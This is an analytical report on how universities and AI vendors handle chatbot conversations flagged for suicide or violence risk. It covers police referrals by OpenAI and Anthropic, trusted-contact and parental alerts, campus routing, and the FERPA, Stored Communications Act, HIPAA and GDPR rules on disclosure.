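Under both universities' pledges, suspected hacking gives staff clearer grounds for reading a student's chats than fear for her life does. San Diego State's exception for critical threats to its computer systems might let staff open the conversations if the alert was serious enough, and UCCS could justify a search as an investigation of a possible policy violation.

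A deployer that refuses to read flagged conversations could lose access to the model. AWS asks customers for information when it detects a possible violation on Bedrock, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. OpenAI can enforce its rules based on an alert that its own staff cannot check. If one student's homework triggered a false alert, a university that never opened the conversation would have trouble showing that the alert was false, and the whole campus could lose the chatbot.

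An analyst can sometimes answer the question by asking people instead of opening the student's chats. The lecturer can confirm that the class is studying web-server flaws, or the student can explain and choose to share the relevant chat. This works badly if someone has stolen the student's account, because a message sent through the account would warn the thief. It would work better for suicide risk, because a counsellor who receives a safety signal can phone the student and ask how she is. The counsellor will usually learn more from her answer than from an old transcript.

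The university could also use confidential computing to keep its own staff from reading conversations. Its key server could release the decryption key only to an attested classifier, which would send the counselling centre a student's name, a category and a severity. Campus administrators would control the storage but could not read its contents. "We cannot see your conversations" would then be much closer to the truth than it is for ChatGPT Edu. The weak point is that whoever sets the key server's rules could later approve a different program. The university could require a second approval from someone outside the administration, such as an ombudsman or a student representative, and publish every change. Because the university could not check a flag against the text, counsellors would have to follow up false alarms as well as real ones.

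## Who is told after a conversation is flagged

A flag helps a student in danger only if somebody acts on it. Escalation involves three decisions: whether a person looks at the flagged conversation, whether the case is serious enough to take further, and whom to tell. Suppose a student writes that her father beats her and that she is afraid to go home for the holidays. If nobody looks at the conversation, or a reviewer mistakes it for a short story, she gets only the chatbot's reply. If the reviewer believes her and alerts her parents, the warning may go to her father.

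The vendor makes all three decisions for a personal account. For a university account, someone has to settle in advance who makes each one, and universities and vendors rarely do so in their public documents.

### OpenAI's early rules and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In August 2025 OpenAI said that when a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, its software passed the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Futurism's Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious that OpenAI might call the police at all. A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an exception for suicidal users under 18. OpenAI would try to reach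 their parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some wanted to warn the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. It banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

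OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and later found that she had opened a second account after the ban. It told the Canadian government that it had changed its referral rules and would have reported the account under the new ones. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the killer "relied heavily on ChatGPT" to plan the shooting and that executives tried to hide the product's role. The June flag is not enough to support the first claim, because OpenAI closed that account eight months before the attack. But the flag does show that detection worked, since the software picked out the right person and trained people read what she had written. They then had to decide whether a frightening conversation without a definite plan justified calling the police.

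Banning her protected OpenAI's product better than it protected the town. The ban took away one source of help with violence, but it also ended the conversation in which a more definite plan might have appeared, and she could open another account. A ban is a reasonable response to misuse of a chatbot, but if the company believes the user may kill somebody, it still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

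The reviewers also lacked information that the police had. Officers had visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned. A report from OpenAI would have given them a reason to review that history. No one can know whether the police would have prevented the attack, but they could have judged the messages better than the reviewers, who had only the messages.

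Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Many users describe gun violence, and most of them are probably novelists, gamers or angry people who will never hurt anyone. If one in 1,000 such users later attacked somebody, a company that reported them all would send the police to 999 people who would not. Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without reporting them, and what their owners did afterwards. But the disagreement among a dozen employees was itself a reason to consult somebody with local knowledge.

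### More flexible criteria and 200 referrals

In April 2026, a few days after Altman's apology, OpenAI described a longer process. Reviewers now send the more serious cases for further investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers can now reach that conclusion even if the user has not named a target, a means and a time.

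This keeps the old standard of danger but lets reviewers infer danger from weaker evidence. The change is sensible because people planning violence have no reason to tell a chatbot their whole plan. It also gives reviewers more room for error in both directions, and outsiders can't check how they use this discretion because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to a company post of 30 October described by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is about 15 a week. The post did not include an earlier figure for comparison, the number of referrals that led to an arrest, or the countries that received them. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

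The other concerned a farmer in Brazil. Police allege that during a two-month period he told ChatGPT he was planning to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they could show whether he kept raising the subject himself or was answering the chatbot's leading questions.

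The dates also make the case poor evidence for the third-quarter figure. If he left custody on 13 August after 54 days, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter began.

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, so two hundred referrals a quarter amount to roughly one user in five million. At that rate, a university with 40,000 users would see one referral about every 30 years, and California State University, with up to 675,000 users, would see one about every two years. A campus safety plan can't rely on OpenAI to call the police, even if the company reviews Edu conversations the same way as personal ones, which is doubtful under the Edu terms.

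OpenAI reports child sexual abuse on a much larger scale. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. Software can match many abuse images against known ones, and the law requires a report, so reviewers have much less to decide than they do with a threat, where they have to predict what a person will do.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful figures would be how many cases reached the final stage of review, how many of those OpenAI reported, and how many of the reported and unreported cases the police later considered dangerous. Without figures on the unreported cases, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has fixed the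 error it made in 2025 or merely reports more people.

The October post also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Both measures stop the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but, as with the Tumbler Ridge ban, the user can continue elsewhere unless a person also reviews the case.

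### The Florida arrest and Anthropic's reports to police

Anthropic made the opposite choice about a user in Florida in September 2026. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators say that Anthropic's software flagged the statements and that human reviewers then reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident (Constantin, 2026, *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*). Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September under a state law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism.

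These are allegations. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff says she told deputies that she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic had made no public comment by early October, so the account of how its reviewers handled the case comes from the police.

The case was easier to escalate than Tumbler Ridge because the alleged messages named a place, mentioned a weapon, and came on consecutive days. Anthropic's reviewers could hardly have known whether she meant what she wrote, and a deputy could learn more from a short visit than they could from another week of messages. But she now faces a felony charge over words she never sent to anyone at the sheriff's office, and she may really have been writing a diary. A rule that relies on explicit statements will catch people who vent in detail and miss those who plan without writing much down.

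*Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026) counts at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's reports, about a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. Anthropic sent his messages and personal data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him but found nothing dangerous.

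Two of these cases involved threats to Anthropic itself. A company can judge a threat to its own building more easily than one to a stranger's roommate, and has more reason to worry about it. We can't tell from a handful of press reports whether Anthropic treats such threats differently, but Anthropic could answer the question by publishing its referrals broken down by type of target.

Anthropic's policies don't make clear how serious a threat must be before the company tells the police. Its privacy policy lets it give them personal data when it believes in good faith that this is needed to prevent serious damage to property or harm to "any person". Its rules for answering government requests are narrower, and normally require valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. The privacy policy would allow Anthropic to report a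 plan to burn down an empty shed. "Any person" also includes the user, so the policy lets Anthropic call the police about a suicidal student, which OpenAI said in 2025 it would not do.

Anthropic's published counts also don't show how often it reports users to the police. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but leaves out the cases that Anthropic refers on its own initiative, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Banned users can appeal to get their accounts back, but no comparable process can undo a police visit. In the same six months, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3%, counting bans of every kind.

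### Sending the police to a suicidal user

The case for calling the police about suicide is that they can reach a student at any hour and force a door if necessary. The vendor may also be the first to know that a student is suicidal. Laura Reiley wrote in The New York Times in 2025 that her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had confided in ChatGPT but did not tell her parents she was suicidal until about two months before her death. If a student writes that an attempt is under way, privacy is a poor reason to give her only a phone number to call.

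Facebook has long used this approach. It said in 2018 that over one year it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people after its systems detected signs of suicide risk. It did not say how many had been in danger or what happened to them afterwards, so the figure shows that a large platform can arrange such visits but not that they save lives.

Scale is a bigger problem for OpenAI. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI sent the police to 1% of them, there would be about 12,000 visits a week, compared with the 15 or so referrals it makes now. Reviewers would remove some false alarms, but they would be judging typed words from people they had never spoken to.

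Some of those visits would go badly. In the United States the officers are usually armed, and about one in five of the people in The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings had a known mental illness. Most of those shootings did not begin with a welfare check, and the risk in any one visit is surely very small. A student may still have good reason to fear a visit, especially if she has had trouble with the police before. Her roommates and neighbours also learn from the visit that something is wrong.

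A visit may end with the student in hospital against her will. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, focusing on borderline patients, whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home. Admission roughly doubled these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The result doesn't apply to people whom any doctor would admit, who are probably in the most immediate danger. But a vendor that lowered its threshold would mostly add borderline cases, for whom forced treatment may do more harm than good.

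The organisations behind the 988 crisis line say that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Counsellors can ask a caller whether she is alone, whether she has decided on a time and whether somebody could come and stay with her, and they can often agree a plan with her instead of calling emergency services. The 2% figure can't simply be applied to chatbot users, because a vendor's reviewer has only the transcript and because callers have chosen to ask for help. It still suggests that most suicidal people don't need the police once somebody is talking to them.

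The police are therefore the right people to tell when a student seems to be in the middle of a suicide attempt and nobody else can reach her in time. For most other students at risk, somebody should talk to them first, but the vendor has few ways to arrange that.

### Trusted contacts and parents

OpenAI's ways of alerting somebody else mostly belong to personal accounts.

| Recipient | What leads to contact | What the recipient learns | On ChatGPT Edu |
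|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | Software and then reviewers find a serious suicide concern | That there is a concern, without any of the chat | Not available |
| Parent linked to a teenager's account | Software and reviewers see possible acute distress, or OpenAI deactivates the account over violence | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe | OpenAI describes the feature for families, not institutions |
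| Crisis line | The user gets in touch | What the user chooses to say | Depends on the user |
| Police | Reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others | The user's identity and messages, in the Brazilian and South Korean cases | Unclear under the Edu terms |
| Campus team | Somebody on campus raises a concern | What that person knows | OpenAI has announced no direct alerts |

Notifying a trusted contact answers the main objection to telling anyone, because the user chose that person while she was well. ChatGPT also warns her, so she can call the contact first. If the contact is her sister, she can say she is in trouble without revealing what she wrote about her sister.

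However, the feature protects only people who set it up. A student who has hidden her thoughts from everyone may not want to name anybody. The contact may be asleep, or may panic and call the police. A controlling partner could pressure a student into naming him, and would then get a notice just as she was thinking of leaving. A university could reduce that danger by letting students name a counsellor instead of a friend or partner, and by asking them to confirm their choice every term.

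A university would have to ask students separately whom to contact about a flagged conversation, rather than use the emergency contacts it already holds. A student who lists her mother in case she breaks a leg has not agreed to let her mother know about a suicidal conversation. If the conversation was about coming out as gay to a hostile family, calling her mother could make the danger much worse.

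OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert by email, text message, phone notification or all three if software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also told linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin, and it is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. In August it added notifications about eating disorders.

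The alerts may be much less dependable than parents assume. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which gets some funding from AI companies, openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. No parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That fits the results, although reviewers may also have recognised some conversations as tests. Either way, a parent who links an account because a child has suddenly become withdrawn could hear nothing during the weeks that matter most. OpenAI may rely on history to avoid false alarms, which would be defensible if parents knew about it, but a parent who expects an alert will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

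Age creates another gap in parental alerts. ChatGPT puts users into its teenage version when they give their age as 13 to 17 or when software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute registered test accounts as adults and then told the chatbot that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days. Most undergraduates are adults, so parental alerts would be of little use to a university even if they worked perfectly. A secondary school that provides accounts should ask whether parents can link to those accounts.

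### Handing a case to a campus team

University staff can do things the vendor can't, such as check on a student in person without sending police, or move a frightened student to another building. To involve them, a university would need safety alerts from the vendor or from its own classifier, and would have to decide who receives each kind of alert.

The counselling centre is the natural place to send alerts about suicide risk. Suppose its on-call clinician gets an alert at 11 pm that gives a student's name and the labels "self-harm" and "high". She phones the student, explains that the university's chatbot flagged a concern, and asks how he is. She shouldn't pretend to be calling by chance, because he will probably guess the real reason and may then distrust the counsellors as well as the chatbot. If he sounds puzzled and says he was writing an essay, the call has taken five minutes of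 his time and caused him some embarrassment. If he doesn't answer, she can try again and then ask trained residence staff to knock on his door. She calls the police if she has reason to think an attempt is happening.

A threat to others needs a different team. Many American universities have a threat-assessment team, usually drawn from student affairs, counselling and campus police, which judges whether somebody is likely to become violent. If a student writes about hurting his roommate, the team can find out whether he has already frightened other people and whether the roommate has asked to move. OpenAI's reviewers lacked this sort of history in the Tumbler Ridge case. The team may also need to read the threatening passage, since a label such as "violence, high" does not identify the possible victim.

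Sending every signal to that team would be a mistake, because its members may be able to recommend suspension and the presence of a police officer turns a request for help into a possible investigation. A suicidal student who receives an email from the threat-assessment office may reasonably conclude that the university sees her as a threat. Routing should therefore depend as much on the classifier's category as on its score, and messages that mention both suicide and violence should go first to a clinician who can bring in the wider team.

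A report of abuse needs even more caution. The signal should go to a confidential adviser who works with survivors, and the adviser should not leave a message that an abuser could read. If the alleged abuser is a lecturer, the signal must not go through his department. The student should usually decide what happens next, because she knows best how the abuser will react.

Schools sometimes contact the police very quickly. In October 2026, officers in Daytona Beach, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'*). Police have to take a threat to a president seriously, and the joke may not have been obvious to whoever saw it. But a school that sends every alarming phrase straight to the police loses the chance to ask a student what she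 meant first.

If a student is missing, the university can also ask the police to send the vendor an emergency request for data. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, compared with 146 ordinary requests for conversation content. The police need to know that the student used ChatGPT and which account, so the campus IT office should be ready to tell them at any hour. For an Edu account, the university may be able to retrieve the conversations faster itself, if its rules allow it.

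A handoff can fail even when everyone has good intentions. The vendor may send an alert to an administrator who left in June, or the IT office may forward it to a counselling inbox that nobody opens until Monday. A university should require the recipient to acknowledge each urgent signal within a few minutes, and have the system call a second person if the first doesn't. It should test this with invented cases at night and during the holidays. A university that can't keep people on call should tell students that nobody is watching, and show them the campus night line's number when they open the chatbot.

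## What privacy law lets an institution see and share

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) allows university staff who are worried about a student to call her family in an emergency, and sometimes without one. It applies to schools and universities that receive money from the US Department of Education. Staff sometimes believe that privacy law forbids such calls, and they usually have FERPA in mind. It is much less clear whether FERPA covers a student's chatbot conversations at all.

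### Education records and the people who may see them

FERPA limits what an institution may disclose from "education records". The U.S. Department of Education's *34 CFR Part 99*, which implements the law, defines these as records that directly relate to a student and are maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. The rights over a child's records pass from the parents to the student when the student turns 18 or enters a university.

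Many of these records have nothing to do with academic work, as NACUA, the association of American university attorneys, stresses. Removing the student's name doesn't always take a record outside the law, because information still counts as identifiable if a reasonable person on campus could work out who she is. But FERPA applies only to information that comes from a record, as AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors* (2024), a registrars' advice column, explains, so it does not impose a general duty of confidentiality. For example, a residence assistant who hears a student crying through the wall and phones the student's sister hasn't disclosed a record.

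A university normally needs a student's written consent to disclose anything from her records. One exception lets it share them with "school officials" who have a "legitimate educational interest". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains this as needing the information to do their jobs. Each university sets its own criteria in an annual notice to students. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists counsellors and information systems specialists as possible officials. The university must take reasonable steps to keep officials out of records they don't need. An on-call counsellor would easily qualify to see a suicide flag, but the student's chemistry lecturer would not.

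FERPA would therefore let a counsellor read a worrying conversation even without an emergency, if the university's criteria covered it. At San Diego State University, the obstacle is the university's own pledge, which is stricter than FERPA.

### When a vendor counts as a school official

A vendor can be a school official too. A rule set out in the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) added contractors to the exception. The vendor must do work that university employees would otherwise do, and the university must have "direct control" over how the vendor uses and keeps the records. The vendor may use them only for the purpose the university shared them for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* compares such a vendor to the company that runs a bank's website, which acts as the bank when a customer checks a balance.

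Direct control is the difficult condition for an AI company to meet. A university can't supervise OpenAI's engineers, so its control has to come from the contract and the product's settings. Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Edu customers control how long OpenAI keeps their data, and OpenAI must inform and consult the university about outside requests for data unless the law forbids it, according to CU Boulder's *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement*. But one purpose for which OpenAI may classify business data is to learn how customers use its services, and that looks more like OpenAI's purpose than the university's.

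Universities already act as if the arrangement qualifies. Carnegie Mellon University's *ChatGPT EDU End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) allows users to enter FERPA-protected data and reserves the university's right to monitor usage.

A vendor that holds education records can disclose them only if the student consents, or if it has an understanding with the university that it may disclose them on the university's behalf under one of FERPA's exceptions. If Edu conversations are education records, OpenAI would need such an understanding before reporting a student's messages to the police. A university that wants the vendor to make emergency reports should therefore authorise them in the contract.

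### Whether chat logs and flags are education records

Neither the regulations nor the U.S. Department of Education's *What is an education record?* mentions chatbot conversations, and no court or agency ruling appears to settle whether they are education records. UCCS correctly tells users that student-record laws apply to any use of AI, but that statement doesn't specify which conversations are education records.

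Suppose a student tells ChatGPT Edu that she wants to die. The conversation arguably meets the definition of an education record because it is about her, her campus account identifies her, and OpenAI stores it on its servers under a contract to provide a service for the university.

The argument against treating a chat as an education record depends on the word "maintained". In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that papers students grade for one another are not education records before the teacher collects them. It associated "maintain" with records that an institution keeps in a central file or a permanent database. On that reading, a chat that the student can delete at any time is more like a notebook in a campus locker. The case for treating the chat as an education record still seems slightly stronger, because the definition expressly includes records that someone else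 keeps for the institution.

A conversation that the university could retrieve but never has may still be an education record, since FERPA protects a disciplinary file even if no staff member has read it. But being able to obtain a document is different from maintaining it. A university can ask the city police for a report about a student, but that doesn't make the police file an education record. This objection is weaker for a licensed chatbot, because the university hired the company that keeps the log. If campus staff download the log into their own software, the university is clearly maintaining it. If the student used a personal account, OpenAI was not acting for the university, so its log is not an education record.

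Finally, suppose the university receives only a flag with the student's name and the words "self-harm, high". Once staff save it in a shared case file, it is almost certainly an education record, whatever the status of the conversation behind it. The argument against treating a flag as an education record is strongest when it appears briefly on a counsellor's phone and nobody saves it. FERPA's definition of education records also excludes a private memory aid that its author shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. The University of Wisconsin–Madison similarly treats AI-written meeting summaries as private notes or education records, depending on how staff use them.

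This classification also affects what students can find out. A university student may inspect her education records and ask the university to amend anything inaccurate or misleading, so she could challenge a mistaken flag from the software. At a secondary school, a pupil's parents usually hold those rights. If chat logs are education records, a father could ask to read what his 15-year-old daughter typed about him. A school should get legal advice before it promises pupils that their chats are private.

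### The health or safety emergency exception

Section 99.36 of the regulations lets an institution disclose information from a student's records without consent if it finds an "articulable and significant threat" to the health or safety of the student or anyone else. The official who decides must be able to explain what the threat is, based on all the information available at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *What does “articulable and significant threat” mean?* The Department won't substitute its judgment for the institution's if the decision had a rational basis. It is therefore unlikely to fault an official for a reasonable disclosure, even if the danger later turns out to be a misunderstanding.

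The institution may tell anyone who needs the information to protect the student or others. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What conditions apply to disclosure of information for Federal or State program* (2022) specifically includes the parents of adult students. A doctor, a police officer or a threatened roommate could also qualify.

FERPA's emergency exception applies only during the emergency and generally doesn't allow a blanket release of a student's records, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA’s health or safety emergency exception*. The guidance gives natural disasters, terrorist attacks, campus shootings and epidemics as examples, but one student's suicide plan can also qualify, because the Department's explanation of the threat test expressly includes a threat to the student herself.

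A flag alone may not be enough to justify telling somebody else about a student. With the illustrative classifier described earlier, about seven of every eight flags concern someone who is not at risk, and an official who has only the label can explain little more than that software produced it. Calling the student first doesn't require an exception, because FERPA lets the university tell her about her own records. Her answer, or her failure to answer, may give the official a much better reason to tell somebody else.

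After an emergency disclosure, the university must record the threat that justified it and the people it told. It must keep this record with the student's other records, and the student may inspect it. A university that phones a student's mother should therefore expect the student to find out, and it would be better if the student heard about the call from the university.

The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. The only disclosure the regulations require under these exceptions is giving students or parents their own records. The regulations also don't require anyone to search for emergencies, so a university that never opens a conversation can comply fully with FERPA. Any duty to look would have to come from another law.

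### What FERPA lets a university tell a family

FERPA allows a university to call a student's family in some cases even when there is no emergency. If parents claim the student as a dependent for US tax purposes, the university may share her education records with them without her consent. It may also tell the parents of a student under 21 that she has broken the rules on alcohol or drugs. SMCCD, a community college district in California, also lists an official's own observation of a student as grounds for talking to parents, because the observation did not come from a record.

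These permissions can be too broad to keep a student safe. If a student tells the chatbot that her father beats her, the emergency exception would hardly justify telling him, because that would not protect her. But the tax exception has no safety test, so if he claims her as a dependent, FERPA would let the university show him the flag. The university needs its own rule against doing that.

### What the vendor may disclose under the Stored Communications Act

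The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' stored messages. Under one exception, quoted here from FindLaw's copy of the text, a company may give the messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that there is a "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" and no time to wait. Like FERPA, the Act allows this disclosure but doesn't require it.

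"Any person" includes the user, so OpenAI's 2025 decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police was a policy choice, at least as far as this Act is concerned. OpenAI's requirement of an imminent and credible risk to others is also stricter than the Act's test. The notes to the United States Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) show that Congress loosened that test in 2002. Before then, a company had to "reasonably" believe that the danger was "immediate".

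The emergency provision doesn't cover disclosure to relatives, friends or private universities. A vendor that wants to send them a message's contents needs another exception, usually consent. Notifying a trusted contact fits this rule well because the user agrees to it in advance. For a university account, the student could consent through the terms of use, or the university might be able to consent as the vendor's subscriber.

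A safety signal is harder to classify as either contents or a record about the user. The Act defines contents to include information about a message's substance or meaning, which seems to cover a label such as "self-harm, high". If the signal is contents, the vendor could use the emergency provision to warn a state university that counts as a governmental entity, but not a private one such as Duke. If it is only a record, the vendor could send it to Duke freely, but would need consent, an emergency or another exception to send it to the state university. A clause in which students consent to the sharing of safety signals would avoid most of this uncertainty.

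The Act probably covers AI chats. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though no human is on the other end. A federal warrant for ChatGPT data also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have just copied standard wording. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel of lawyers who agreed that many chatbots are likely to fall under the Act, but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

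The California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act didn't cover Meta and Snap because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. Other vendors could argue the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says it has asked the state's Supreme Court to overrule the decision. That argument would apply most easily to free ChatGPT accounts whose conversations OpenAI uses for training. It would apply less easily to Edu accounts, where the contracts forbid training, although OpenAI's right to study how customers use its services gives it some support. If the Act didn't cover a vendor, it wouldn't stop the vendor from warning a student's sister, but it also wouldn't protect the conversation from other disclosures.

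A chatbot that a university builds and offers only to its own members may not be a service "to the public". In that case the Act's ban on disclosure would not restrict the university, but it could still restrict the chatbot's vendor.

### Counselling records and health data

HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the businesses that process their transactions. Carnegie Mellon bars users from entering HIPAA-protected data into ChatGPT Edu, which should stop a clinician from pasting in a patient's file. But HIPAA doesn't protect what a student types about her own depression, because neither she nor the university's chatbot is acting as a healthcare provider.

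HIPAA usually doesn't cover campus counselling records either. FERPA has a separate category of "treatment records", which a clinician makes and uses only to treat a student and shares only with others treating that student. HIPAA excludes both treatment records and education records, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services and U.S. Department of Education's *Joint Guidance on the Application of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2019). If the counselling centre shares treatment records for another purpose, they become education records, and it needs the student's consent or a FERPA exception. State confidentiality laws and professional ethics may restrict the counsellor further.

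A chat log is very unlikely to be a treatment record, because no clinician made it. A flag might qualify if it goes directly to a clinician who uses it only to treat the student. It probably would not if it went through the IT office first, so where the university sends the flag could determine how much protection it gets.

HIPAA applies to many hospitals outside the university. A hospital treating a student after an overdose may share information with anyone who can prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent" threat, including relatives, friends and the police. HIPAA presumes the clinician judged the threat in good faith.

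European law also regulates the scanning that produces a flag. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, an organisation needs a legal ground for processing personal data. Protecting someone's "vital interests", essentially their life, is one. Health data need a further ground, and a label such as "self-harm, high" would almost certainly count as health data. Vital interests can serve as that further ground only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This could justify telling paramedics about an unconscious student, but it would be a poor basis for scanning the conversations of 40,000 students who are able to consent. For that, the university would need explicit consent or a suitable national law. British law, for example, allows some processing without consent to safeguard children and adults at risk.

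### A signal at 2 a.m.

Suppose an American state university licenses a chatbot under a contract that has the vendor send the university safety signals. Students have consented to those signals. At 2 a.m. the on-call counsellor receives a student's name and the words "self-harm, high severity".

| Party | What it may open | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The conversation, if the contract allows review | The university, as the students agreed; the police, if it believes there is an emergency; her family, only with consent if it reveals contents |
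| Counsellor | The signal, and her treatment records if he is treating her | The student; staff who need to help her; family or police, if he can explain the threat |
| IT security staff | The conversation, if the university's FERPA criteria and its pledge both allow it | The counsellor |
| Residence staff | Her name, room and the reason for concern | The counsellor, and emergency services if she is in danger |
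| Campus police | What they need in order to find and protect her | Anyone who needs the information to protect her |

The counsellor phones the student. If she convinces him that she was writing an essay, he has no emergency to justify telling her parents. The university may have to keep the signal private as an education record, and she can ask the university to correct her file.

Suppose instead that she doesn't answer, and her roommate tells residence staff that she has given away her laptop and left without her coat. The counsellor can now describe a serious and specific threat. He may ask campus police to look for her and ask her mother where she might have gone. He should tell the mother that staff are worried and can't find her daughter, but the mother doesn't need a transcript.

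Staff might also want to open the student's latest conversation for a clue to where she is. FERPA would probably allow this, as long as they looked only for what they needed. The university's own pledge might still forbid it, as San Diego State's does. When a university writes its pledge, it should decide whether to allow such searches, because a counsellor can't change the pledge during an emergency.

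## Legal duties to look for danger and to act on it

FERPA allows a counsellor to call a missing student's mother but doesn't require it. Other laws sometimes require action, and they impose three separate duties. A duty to monitor requires an institution to look for danger. A duty to respond requires it to take reasonable steps about a danger it already knows of. A duty to report requires it to tell a particular authority, such as the police or a child-protection agency. For example, a university might have to help a student once the dean learns of the student's suicide plan, without having to search anyone's chats for such plans.

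American courts have mostly dealt with the duty to respond to danger. Their general rule is that people do not have to protect others from a danger they did not create. Courts make exceptions for "special relationships", such as those between a hotel and its guests or a therapist and a patient.

### Therapists and the people their patients threaten

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, allegedly told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then ordered staff to destroy the psychologist's notes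 and take no further steps to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once the therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The therapists had told the police, but the court let the parents argue that the therapists should also have warned Tarasoff. It rejected the claim against the police officers, who had no special relationship with Poddar, the patient.

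Professional societies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The California Supreme Court replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It added that a therapist need only exercise ordinary professional skill and isn't negligent just because a prediction turns out wrong. This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot vendor, because a therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients and may give one such warning in a career, while a vendor with a billion users could give thousands a week.

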